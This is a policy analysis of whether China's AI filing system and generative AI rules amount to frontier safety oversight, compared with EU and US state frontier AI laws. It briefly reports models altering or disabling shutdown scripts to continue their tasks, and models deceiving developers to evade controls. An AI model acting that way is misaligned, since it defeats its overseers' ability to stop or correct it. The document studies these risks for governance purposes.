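# Whether China's algorithm filing and generative AI rules amount to frontier safety oversight

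## China's AI rules and the question of comparability

*Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes the rules China issued in 2023 as the world's first binding rules written specifically for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, which can keep the chatbot offline until it is satisfied. Does that power amount to frontier safety oversight, in which a state checks the most capable AI models for the risk of catastrophe?

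The filing system gives Chinese regulators real power. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares it with the British register of government algorithms, which has no approval step. In China, a company that fails to file may be unable to launch its product, or may have to withdraw it or pay a fine, and in extreme cases its responsible staff may face criminal charges. By November 2025 the Chinese registry held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. But strict approval rules can target risks other than frontier safety. The CAC could hold back a chatbot over an answer about Taiwan without checking whether the model would help someone grow a pathogen.

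### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas a recommendation algorithm only picks the next video. The definition is relative, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. On a strict reading, China may have no frontier models. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) cite independent assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models by mid-2026. The question of oversight still matters, because with a lag of that length, an ability that appears in a US model in January will probably be in a Chinese one by September.

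Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly from AI-aided biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or from loss of control over AI systems. Developers use similar categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has risk tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Most of the harm that AI regulation deals with is much smaller in scale. A biased hiring tool or a defamatory answer injures particular people, and a court can often remedy some of the harm afterwards. Oversight of catastrophic risk relies heavily on checks before release because courts could not provide such a remedy after an engineered epidemic.

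Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intent in ways that people cannot stop or correct. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese policy document, cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue their task. Such early signs are not loss of control as long as operators can still cut the power, but the same behaviour would be more worrying in a more capable system with wider access to other computers.

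### Why anyone would judge China's rules

The risks of frontier models cross borders, and the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. Several proposals respond by making a country's access to chips or markets depend on its AI rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also attaches safety conditions to chip exports. Other proposals would have states ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Governments have also begun to bargain over access to the models themselves. In June 2026, after Washington cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's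 most advanced systems, G7 delegates discussed readmitting a few "trusted partners", according to Rose, Rinke and Payne's (2026) report from the summit, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

These are mostly ideas. The G7 talks were exploratory and had produced no agreement when The Next Web published *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE considers even a grand agreement between the EU and the United States unfeasible for now. It suggests that the two could later form a "club" with other like-minded democracies, which would presumably leave China out whatever its rules contained. Members of a club that admitted countries for the quality of their rules would have to decide on comparability, meaning whether a foreign regime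 protects against the same risks well enough to be treated like one's own. China would be an awkward applicant. Its developers are close to the frontier and its regulator can block a launch, but its rules grew out of control over online speech. Any verdict needs criteria fixed in advance and an accurate picture of which Chinese documents exist and what force they have.

### The main instruments

The CAC issues the binding rules, usually together with other ministries. Six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, signed the 2023 rules on generative AI. The supporting standards come from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and most of its AI safety standards. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the main generative AI standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

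TC260's output is not independent of the CAC, although the committee is formally a separate body. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee as a channel through which the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy. Xinhua's notice of the latest framework, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the CAC with guiding the work and lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters.

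The main instruments, in order of date, are these:

- March 2022: the provisions on recommendation algorithms take effect and create the algorithm registry. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* traces them to public anger over price discrimination by online shops and the treatment of delivery workers.
- January 2023: the deep synthesis provisions take effect. They extend filing to synthetic images, video and voices, and require labels on them.
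- 15 August 2023: the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services take effect. They bring chatbots and other public generative AI services under filing and security assessment.
- 29 February 2024: TC260 publishes TC260-003, a technical document with basic requirements for generative AI services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy texts, counts more than 30 named risks in it.
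- 9 September 2024: TC260 releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a general guide to AI risks and countermeasures. Version 2.0 follows on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.
- 1 November 2025: the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 takes effect, just over six months after its issue on 25 April. It turns the requirements of TC260-003 into a national standard.

Each of the three CAC rules followed a product that had already reached the public. The CAC can issue rules quickly. It published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July, whereas the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can take years to pass a law.

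That speed makes it easy to cite the wrong version. The April draft would have required every provider of public generative AI to apply for a security assessment, but that rule never took effect. The Library of Congress (2023) pointed out when the final text came out that Article 17 limits the requirement to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". That phrase came from the earlier rules on algorithms, and it now determines who must file and be assessed.

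### Which of these documents bind

Chinese rules come in ranks, and the rank determines what a company risks by ignoring one.

| Rank | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law | Binding |
| Departmental regulation | Interim Measures | Binding within the issuing agencies' field |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | The standard on labelling AI content, in draft in September 2024 | Binding once final and in force |
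| Recommended standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025 | Not binding in itself |
| Technical document | TC260-003 | Not binding in itself |
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | None |

The three CAC rules in the dated list are departmental regulations, and none of the other instruments listed is a law. Departmental regulations rank below the laws of the National People's Congress and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, but they still bind companies. Pi and colleagues call rules of this kind the main tools through which Chinese agencies impose and enforce duties. Article 1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated by Digital Policy Alert, names four laws as the measures' basis, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative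 plan in June 2023, but by 2025 there was no rush to pass one, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

The standards are harder to classify as binding or voluntary. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so GB/T 45654-2025 has no legal force of its own, even though it repeatedly uses the word "shall". In practice, a company would be unwise to ignore it. The standard's introduction, in CSET's translation (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026), describes it as supporting filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large models. A provider might in principle satisfy the CAC another way, but there is little apparent reason to try.

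Scholars sometimes describe a Chinese standard by its practical effect rather than its legal status. Zou and Zhang, for example, call TC260-003 a set of "mandatory" technical standards, which fairly describes how a company experiences it but misstates its legal rank. A foreign assessor who repeats the word "mandatory" will credit China with a binding safety standard that it does not have. Dismissing a standard as optional because the "T" in its number marks it as recommended would also be a mistake, since companies still have to reckon with it. It makes sense to record legal force and practical force separately, and to leave some doubt over the second, because CSET's translators think it unclear how far the state can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654-2025 in such a competitive industry.

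A requirement can also rise in rank. Zou and Zhang explain that voluntary guidelines let Chinese regulators see how companies respond before making something compulsory. For example, TC260 issued a voluntary guide to labeling AI-generated content in August 2023, and a draft regulation and a draft mandatory standard followed in September 2024. A requirement's low rank today is therefore weak evidence of its rank in two years. But the current rank is still the one that counts, and no club could sensibly grant access because a requirement might later rise.

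The document in the list that addresses catastrophic risk most directly, the AI Safety Governance Framework, has no legal force. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating voluntary guidance and binding rules as interchangeable, because guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding rule and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

### One word for safety and security

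The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose. English speakers tend to use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for protecting against deliberate attack or, in "national security", for protecting the state. GB/T 45654-2025 uses "security" in its own English title, but CSET's translators chose "safety", reasoning that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. TC260, the committee that produced the standard, uses "safety" in the official English text of its Framework, although the Chinese titles of both documents use *anquan*.

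The translation matters because many researchers writing in English use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe and loss of control. A foreign official who reads that a Chinese model has passed its "safety assessment" may well imagine experts testing it for knowledge of weapons. But the first group of risks in GB/T 45654-2025 is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes harm to the national image.

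In December 2024 seventeen Chinese technology companies signed commitments on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as a sign that leading developers in China and abroad agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville disagreed in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Colville pointed out that ten of the companies had also contributed to the new standards on generative AI, which put the political security of the regime first. In Colville's view, the pledge probably used *anquan* in the same sense.

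Colville is right that the word proves nothing about catastrophic risk. But I think the standards are also weaker evidence of what the companies meant by the pledge than they first appear.

A company that helps draft a content standard can also worry about bioweapons. There is also separate evidence of official interest in the larger risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and pointed to the February 2025 launch of a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The 2026 Framework uses the phrase 灾难性风险, which translates unambiguously as "catastrophic risk".

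A foreign assessor can mistake a rule on political speech for a safeguard against catastrophe, or dismiss a real safeguard as censorship, because the same word appears in the titles of both. Assessors can avoid these errors by ignoring the titles and checking the Chinese text for the harm each clause is meant to prevent, since "subversion of state power" and "loss of human control" are hard to confuse in either language.

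## Setting the test for frontier safety oversight

Countries that set conditions on access to their chips or markets can hardly demand more of China than of their own companies. A fair test therefore starts from the frontier AI laws already passed within the countries and blocs likely to join in setting such conditions. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois each have one.

### Four frontier laws

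The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. This is close to catastrophic risk, but the legal definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, also includes harm to fundamental rights. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. *Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

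The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contains much of the detail, in a safety and security chapter that applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its *Article 55* duties in some other adequate way. The code is therefore roughly comparable to a Chinese recommended (GB/T) standard, which companies may in theory ignore. An assessor who counts the code in the EU's favour should be willing to count a GB/T standard that deals with the same risks.

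California relies mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies and manages these risks. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model.

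New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, and then replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. But New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents.

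Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which follows the Californian model but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on companies' own documents to verifying them.

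| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits a year later |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Fullest duties above $500 million revenue |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
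| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Code calls for external evaluators, with exceptions | No required audit | No required audit | Annual audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Eight criteria

The contents of these laws suggest eight criteria for frontier safety oversight. Each comes with a question that an assessor can answer from documents, records or tests:

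1. Hazards covered: does any rule require an assessment of whether a model could aid a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or escape human control?
2. Models covered: do the country's most capable models fall under the rules, whoever develops them and however they reach users?
3. Stages covered: do duties begin before release, and do they extend to models that a company uses only internally?
4. Evidence demanded of developers: must the developer produce test results on dangerous abilities and safeguards, or only describe its procedures?
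5. Independent checking: does anyone outside the company test the model or verify the company's account of it?
6. Power to stop a release: can an authority block, delay or withdraw a model because of catastrophic risk?
7. Incident reporting: must developers tell an authority about dangerous failures, and how soon?
8. Enforcement: what penalties can an authority impose for breaking these duties, and has it ever imposed any?

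All four laws define hazards, specify which models or developers they cover, require incident reports and carry fines. They are less consistent on the other criteria. Illinois has the clearest requirement for independent checks. The laws offer the least support for a power to stop a release, but it belongs in the test because a regulator that finds a dangerous model needs some way to act.

### Where the laws fall short

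None of the four laws meets all eight criteria well. California's list of hazards, for example, includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the definition. The EU's code treats cyber offence as a risk whether or not a person is directing the model.

Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model while staying below the threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The revenue threshold would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with few sales from the duty to publish a framework. It therefore makes more sense to judge a foreign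 regime by whether its rules cover the country's strongest models than by whether it uses the same thresholds.

Internal use matters because an unreleased model can still be stolen or evade its developer's controls. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Illinois also requires regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). In the EU, some duties may not apply to models used purely internally, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from that exception.

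These laws differ in the quality of evidence they demand. EU law requires evaluations of the model, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 requires a company to explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk but sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* likewise notes that the law has no rigid testing regime. A company that tests badly might therefore comply with SB 53 if it describes its tests honestly.

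California also has no systematic way to find out whether a company follows its own framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). The Illinois audit should help, and the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. But Carahsoft, a technology vendor, summarises the audit as a check of compliance with the developer's own framework, so a company with undemanding rules could pass every year.

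None of the four laws requires official approval before a model goes on sale. The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving regulators the power to stop a release. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The three state laws rely on publicity and penalties. On this criterion China's procedure, as written, looks stronger than any of the four laws, which is one reason to assess each criterion separately instead of forming a general impression of strictness.

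Incident reporting also has limits. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which is reportable without injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York uses similar wording (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Many near misses would go unreported, although they could reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

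The fines may not deter a rich company. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU maximum is a more serious threat, at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026).

The gaps make these laws harder to use as a standard. If China fails a criterion that California also fails, the failure is relevant to the safety of Chinese models but is a poor reason to treat the two regimes differently. An assessor should note how far both China and the jurisdictions whose laws set the standard fall short of the criterion.

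### How other fields judge foreign rules

Judging another country's safeguards is an old problem in trade and data protection. In the *Schrems* judgment of 2015, a case about Facebook's transfers of user data to the United States, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may declare a foreign country's protection adequate only if it is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The foreign country may use different means if they are effective in practice. The Commission must therefore examine both the rules and how the country secures compliance, and repeat the check periodically. The court struck down the EU's data arrangement with the United States in that case, and struck down its replacement in 2020. Access by US intelligence agencies was central to both disputes, so an assessor who had read only the privacy commitments would have missed the problem.

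The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health is based more directly on results. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept a foreign measure that differs from its own if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that it achieves the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporting country must also allow reasonable access for inspection and testing. This works well when results can be measured. For example, if two countries use different methods to kill bacteria in meat, a laboratory can count how many bacteria survive each one.

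The WTO's *Shrimp* dispute began when the United States banned shrimp from countries that, in its view, did not protect sea turtles adequately. In practice, US officials required these countries to adopt essentially the same policy as their own, which centred on a device that lets turtles escape from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had applied the ban in an arbitrary and unjustifiably discriminatory way, partly because officials had not considered whether the American policy suited conditions elsewhere. The United States then agreed to admit shrimp from countries whose programmes were "comparable in effectiveness". Malaysia objected again, but the Appellate Body accepted the revised approach in 2001.

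An assessor could compare AI rules by their text, purpose or results. Comparing texts is easy, and anyone can repeat it. But, like the first American shrimp policy, it penalises a country that reaches the same end by another route. It also rewards a country that copies SB 53 word for word and never enforces it.

A comparison of purposes is indispensable for China, given the double meaning of *anquan*. Still, a sincere purpose does not make a rule effective.

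The club ultimately cares about results, but results are unusually hard to observe in frontier safety. An assessor can learn almost nothing about a country's oversight from a year without an engineered epidemic, because there would probably have been no epidemic anyway. Assessors have to use indirect evidence, such as whether released models refuse to help with weapons and whether a regulator has ever held back a dangerous model. This evidence is useful but can mislead, because a model that refuses a crude request may comply with a cleverly worded one.

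The data protection approach seems the best fit for AI because it lets countries use different means towards the same purpose but still requires evidence that those means work. "Comparable in effectiveness" describes the goal well, but much of the evidence will have to come from how regulators and companies behave. This kind of judgment can also cover a single duty. For example, New York's RAISE Act already lets the state office that administers it approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

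### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave the supervision of companies mainly to national regulators. The organization would set minimum standards, then check whether a state had written them into law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also check whether the state's system achieved a defined set of outcomes. This last check comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that assesses countries on 11 outcomes related to money laundering and terrorist financing.

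Certification would matter because participating states would ban AI-related imports from uncertified jurisdictions and could also withhold advanced chips. In one version, states would have to adopt these restrictions themselves to be certified. Countries normally hope that others will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but in this version punishment would be the default, and countries would have to cooperate to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would need more political will at the start and might collapse if a few large markets left.

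The design borrows heavily from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for national authorities but does not license pilots or aircraft itself. It audits each state's safety oversight against eight "critical elements", according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses foreign authorities. China also judges foreign aviation rules. Its civil aviation law recognises other countries' certificates if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. China could therefore hardly object to the principle of judging foreign safety rules, although it helped to set the aviation standards and might have no say in the standards set by a club.

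The money-laundering precedent is less reassuring. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess, so nobody can be sure how much crime the extra compliance prevented. An AI certifier's effect would be even harder to measure, since it would be trying to prevent events that may never have happened before.

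In their 2023 proposal, Trager and colleagues also assumed more demanding domestic laws than most legislatures have since passed. They thought countries would probably combine liability with licensing or a close substitute. Their sample standards include licences for AI companies, large data centres, and models above about 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of California's threshold. None of the four laws requires a licence. China's filing system is closer to licensing, at least in form.

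Secrecy limits how much any certifier could see. Governments with leading AI companies will not want foreign inspectors to learn how those companies train their models, so the proposal leaves company inspections to domestic regulators and offers international monitoring to states that want it. This protects trade secrets, but the certifier would depend on what the domestic regulator reveals. That would be especially awkward with China, because the certifier would be judging the regulator's own priorities, among other things. Powerful states' interests also diverge more in AI than in aviation, and some might use monitoring to spy. A club of aligned countries could start sooner and share information more easily, but Trager and colleagues warn that outsiders would see it as less legitimate and so be less inclined to follow its standards.

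They also believe that WTO rules would probably permit trade restrictions that protect life or security, do not discriminate arbitrarily and pass a "necessity test". The test weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, the harm to trade and whether a milder alternative is available. They reach this view partly because they assume the restrictions would follow internationally agreed standards. A club that wrote its own standards and used them to exclude China would have a weaker case, particularly if its members did not meet those standards themselves.

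### Text, practice and results

The rest of this report assesses text, practice and results separately under each criterion, and records missing evidence as missing, not as failure. Text means what a rule requires, which harm it addresses and what legal force it has. Practice means what regulators and companies do. Results are observable effects, such as how a released model responds to a request for help with a weapon.

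Other assessments also distinguish between having rules and acting on them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how the FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization monitor whether countries adopt good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. For oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), the country ranking in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives its two highest grades only where regulators have both written rules and taken action.

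California shows why missing evidence needs its own category. SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents, but the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state's first report on them is not due until 2027. An outsider in December 2026 therefore has little basis for judging whether companies report what they should, and even less for judging whether the reports have prevented any harm. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the law has failed, and the same caution applies when the CAC does not publish its test results.

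Secrecy can also hide the rules themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security partly because governments often do not publish their rules in those fields, which means a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. But if a published standard lists every risk a company must test for and omits pathogens, a researcher can conclude that the standard does not require testing for them, even though the authorities may run other tests in private.

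Missing evidence does not count as success either. The food agreement places the burden of proof on the exporter, and a club could place it on an applicant that kept its test results secret. An assessor can also sometimes learn from what a regulator does not publish. If the regulator regularly publicises penalties for forbidden political content but has never announced one for a missing biosecurity test, the assessor has some reason to suspect that it has never imposed one.

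## Checking which models and stages the rules cover

Two articles of the Interim Measures largely determine whether China's rules cover its most capable models and at what stage coverage begins. Article 2 defines which uses of generative AI the Measures cover. Article 17 requires filing and a security assessment for some of those uses.

### Services to the public

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology but, in China Law Translate's translation, "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The Measures also cover foreign services offered to the mainland public, and under Article 20 the CAC can have these blocked if they break Chinese rules.

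The duties therefore depend on the service, not the model. Even those that cover training apply only to providers of public services. Article 7 requires these providers to use lawful training data and lawful base models, and Article 8 requires them to set clear rules for the people who label data. The Measures do not require a developer to notify an authority before training a model, or to test it for dangerous abilities during training.

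The Measures do not define "the public". Luo and Dan (2023), in *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*, expected regulators to interpret the term case by case. The 2026 measures on AI that imitates human personality and emotional contact, in force since 15 July, also apply only to services for the public in China, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

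### A trigger designed for online crowds

The Article 17 duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase either, but it predates the chatbots it now covers by several years. Faegre Drinker's *China Issues Rule on Security Assessment of New Technologies* (2017) describes a CAC rule that made online news services assess new technologies with the power to shift public opinion or mobilise people. According to the translation by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, the same two qualities determined the level of the assessment.

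A 2018 regulation extended the idea well beyond news. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streaming, along with any other service that offers a channel for public opinion or could incite people to particular activities. Providers had to assess how they verified users' identities, kept logs and dealt with unlawful posts, as well as "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", which referred to control over crowds rather than machines. China Media Project read the regulation as an attempt to make the internet politically safer for the government and the Communist Party rather than safer for its users.

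A surge in users or a new technology could require a fresh assessment, but only if it greatly changed the service's influence on public opinion or its power to mobilise people. Officials could also demand an assessment on other grounds by giving written notice. In principle, they could do this out of concern about a model's abilities, though the regulation's list of things to assess would give them little help.

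Officials now apply the trigger broadly to generative AI. Pi and colleagues find that in practice it covers all public-facing AI services, including image generators and any API (an interface that lets other software call a model) open to users. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that Chinese lawyers interviewed in spring 2024 agreed that the filing covers public-facing products, and that industry anecdotes suggested it might also cover some business-only products. Running a model on the user's own device does not exempt a service either. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that seven on-device services for mobile phones had completed filing by July.

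The trigger selects models by their influence on public debate, however broadly officials read it. Neither article mentions capability or the computing power used in training, although China's 2026 draft export controls do contain a compute threshold. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* points out that the Measures also do not single out high-risk services. A company therefore needs an assessment for a mediocre public chatbot but may not need one for a much stronger model that only its own engineers use. A model that helps a few laboratories design proteins could matter a great deal for biosecurity and have almost no influence on public opinion.

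One advantage of selecting models by reach is that it covers cheaply trained models that would fall below the thresholds in EU and American law, provided the public can use them.

### From the draft to the final text

The April 2023 draft may have gone further than the final rules, depending on how the Chinese is read. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) says the draft covers "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as services to the public, which suggests the CAC planned to regulate laboratories and then changed its mind. But the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using such products in order to serve the public. On that reading, the draft also excluded purely internal research.

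Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the draft and final versions, shows that the final text dropped the word 研发 (research and development) from this sentence. The CAC also added the explicit exclusion. The final text therefore certainly settled whether the rules cover internal research, but the draft is weak evidence that China ever meant to oversee it. The final text also removed code from the list of outputs that define generative AI, though code presumably still counts as "other content".

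The final text also limited the security assessment to services that meet the trigger, but the broad reading of the trigger has since undone much of that change.

Other revisions softened the duties. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy and sets no deadline for retraining. The Library of Congress notes that the CAC also removed a requirement to collect users' real identities and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $13,900).

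Industry seems to have played a large part in this. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, link several changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes affiliated with government bodies. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, write that the exclusion followed public comments, greatly reduced the burden on developers, and reassured companies that wanted to use AI for their own office work. They connect the final text's new support for innovation with American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. These are outside explanations, but they all concern costs and growth. Neither account mentions an official finding that unreleased models are safe.

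### Five cases

A company that opens a chatbot to the mainland public has the clearest duties. It must complete algorithm filing and the stricter generative AI filing, supported by a security assessment. Using a foreign model does not exempt it, because a Chinese company that builds a foreign service into its own public product must also comply, as Duan and colleagues explain. The duties are less clear in borderline cases. For example, the Measures do not specify whether a trial with 200 invited users is a service to the public.

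An app that calls an already filed model normally needs only registration, the lighter local procedure. In January and February 2026, 46 apps or functions completed registration and 48 services completed filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The app's owner probably counts as a provider itself, according to Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures*. The model's developer may be one too, and Luo and Dan point out that the Measures do not divide the duties between them. The Measures also do not specify how far the app's owner can retrain the model, or connect it to tools such as a web browser, before needing a new assessment. Such changes could make a model much more dangerous than the version officials saw.

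It is less clear whether the rules cover an enterprise-only service. Under Article 2, a model supplied to one bank for its staff appears to fall outside the Measures. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports excluding both internal use and supply between enterprises. But the older deep synthesis provisions are wider. According to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, they require algorithm filing from "technical supporters" as well as service providers where the trigger applies.

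Companies file on this basis. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its consumer chatbot and another for the products it sells to businesses, and filings for technical support to enterprise clients make up about a fifth of the registry. It remains unclear when such a supplier must also complete the stricter generative AI filing. An API that any small business can sign up for looks much more like a public service than a contract with one bank does, and the supplier may not know whether its clients will pass the model's answers on to the public.

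The Interim Measures do not require a company to file a frontier model that it uses only for its own AI research. This is the most serious of the five gaps for catastrophic risk, because such a model might be the most capable in the country. California at least asks large developers for summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

I don't think the Measures cover internal research at a company with a public chatbot, because the opening sentence of Article 2 limits them to using AI to provide services to the public. The wording of the exclusion leaves a small doubt, though. It covers bodies that "have not provided" public services, and most large developers have provided them, so a regulator could argue that those developers lose the exclusion for all their models.

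The last case is a developer that publishes a model's weights on a foreign website before it launches any service in China. Open weights are central to Chinese AI. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the risks that Chinese AI poses to US security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems this way. On the most natural reading of the Interim Measures, the developer has nothing to file, because the Measures regulate services that generate content for the mainland public and the developer has only published weights. If another company later uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China, that company must go through the filing procedure, but by then anyone abroad may have had the weights for months.

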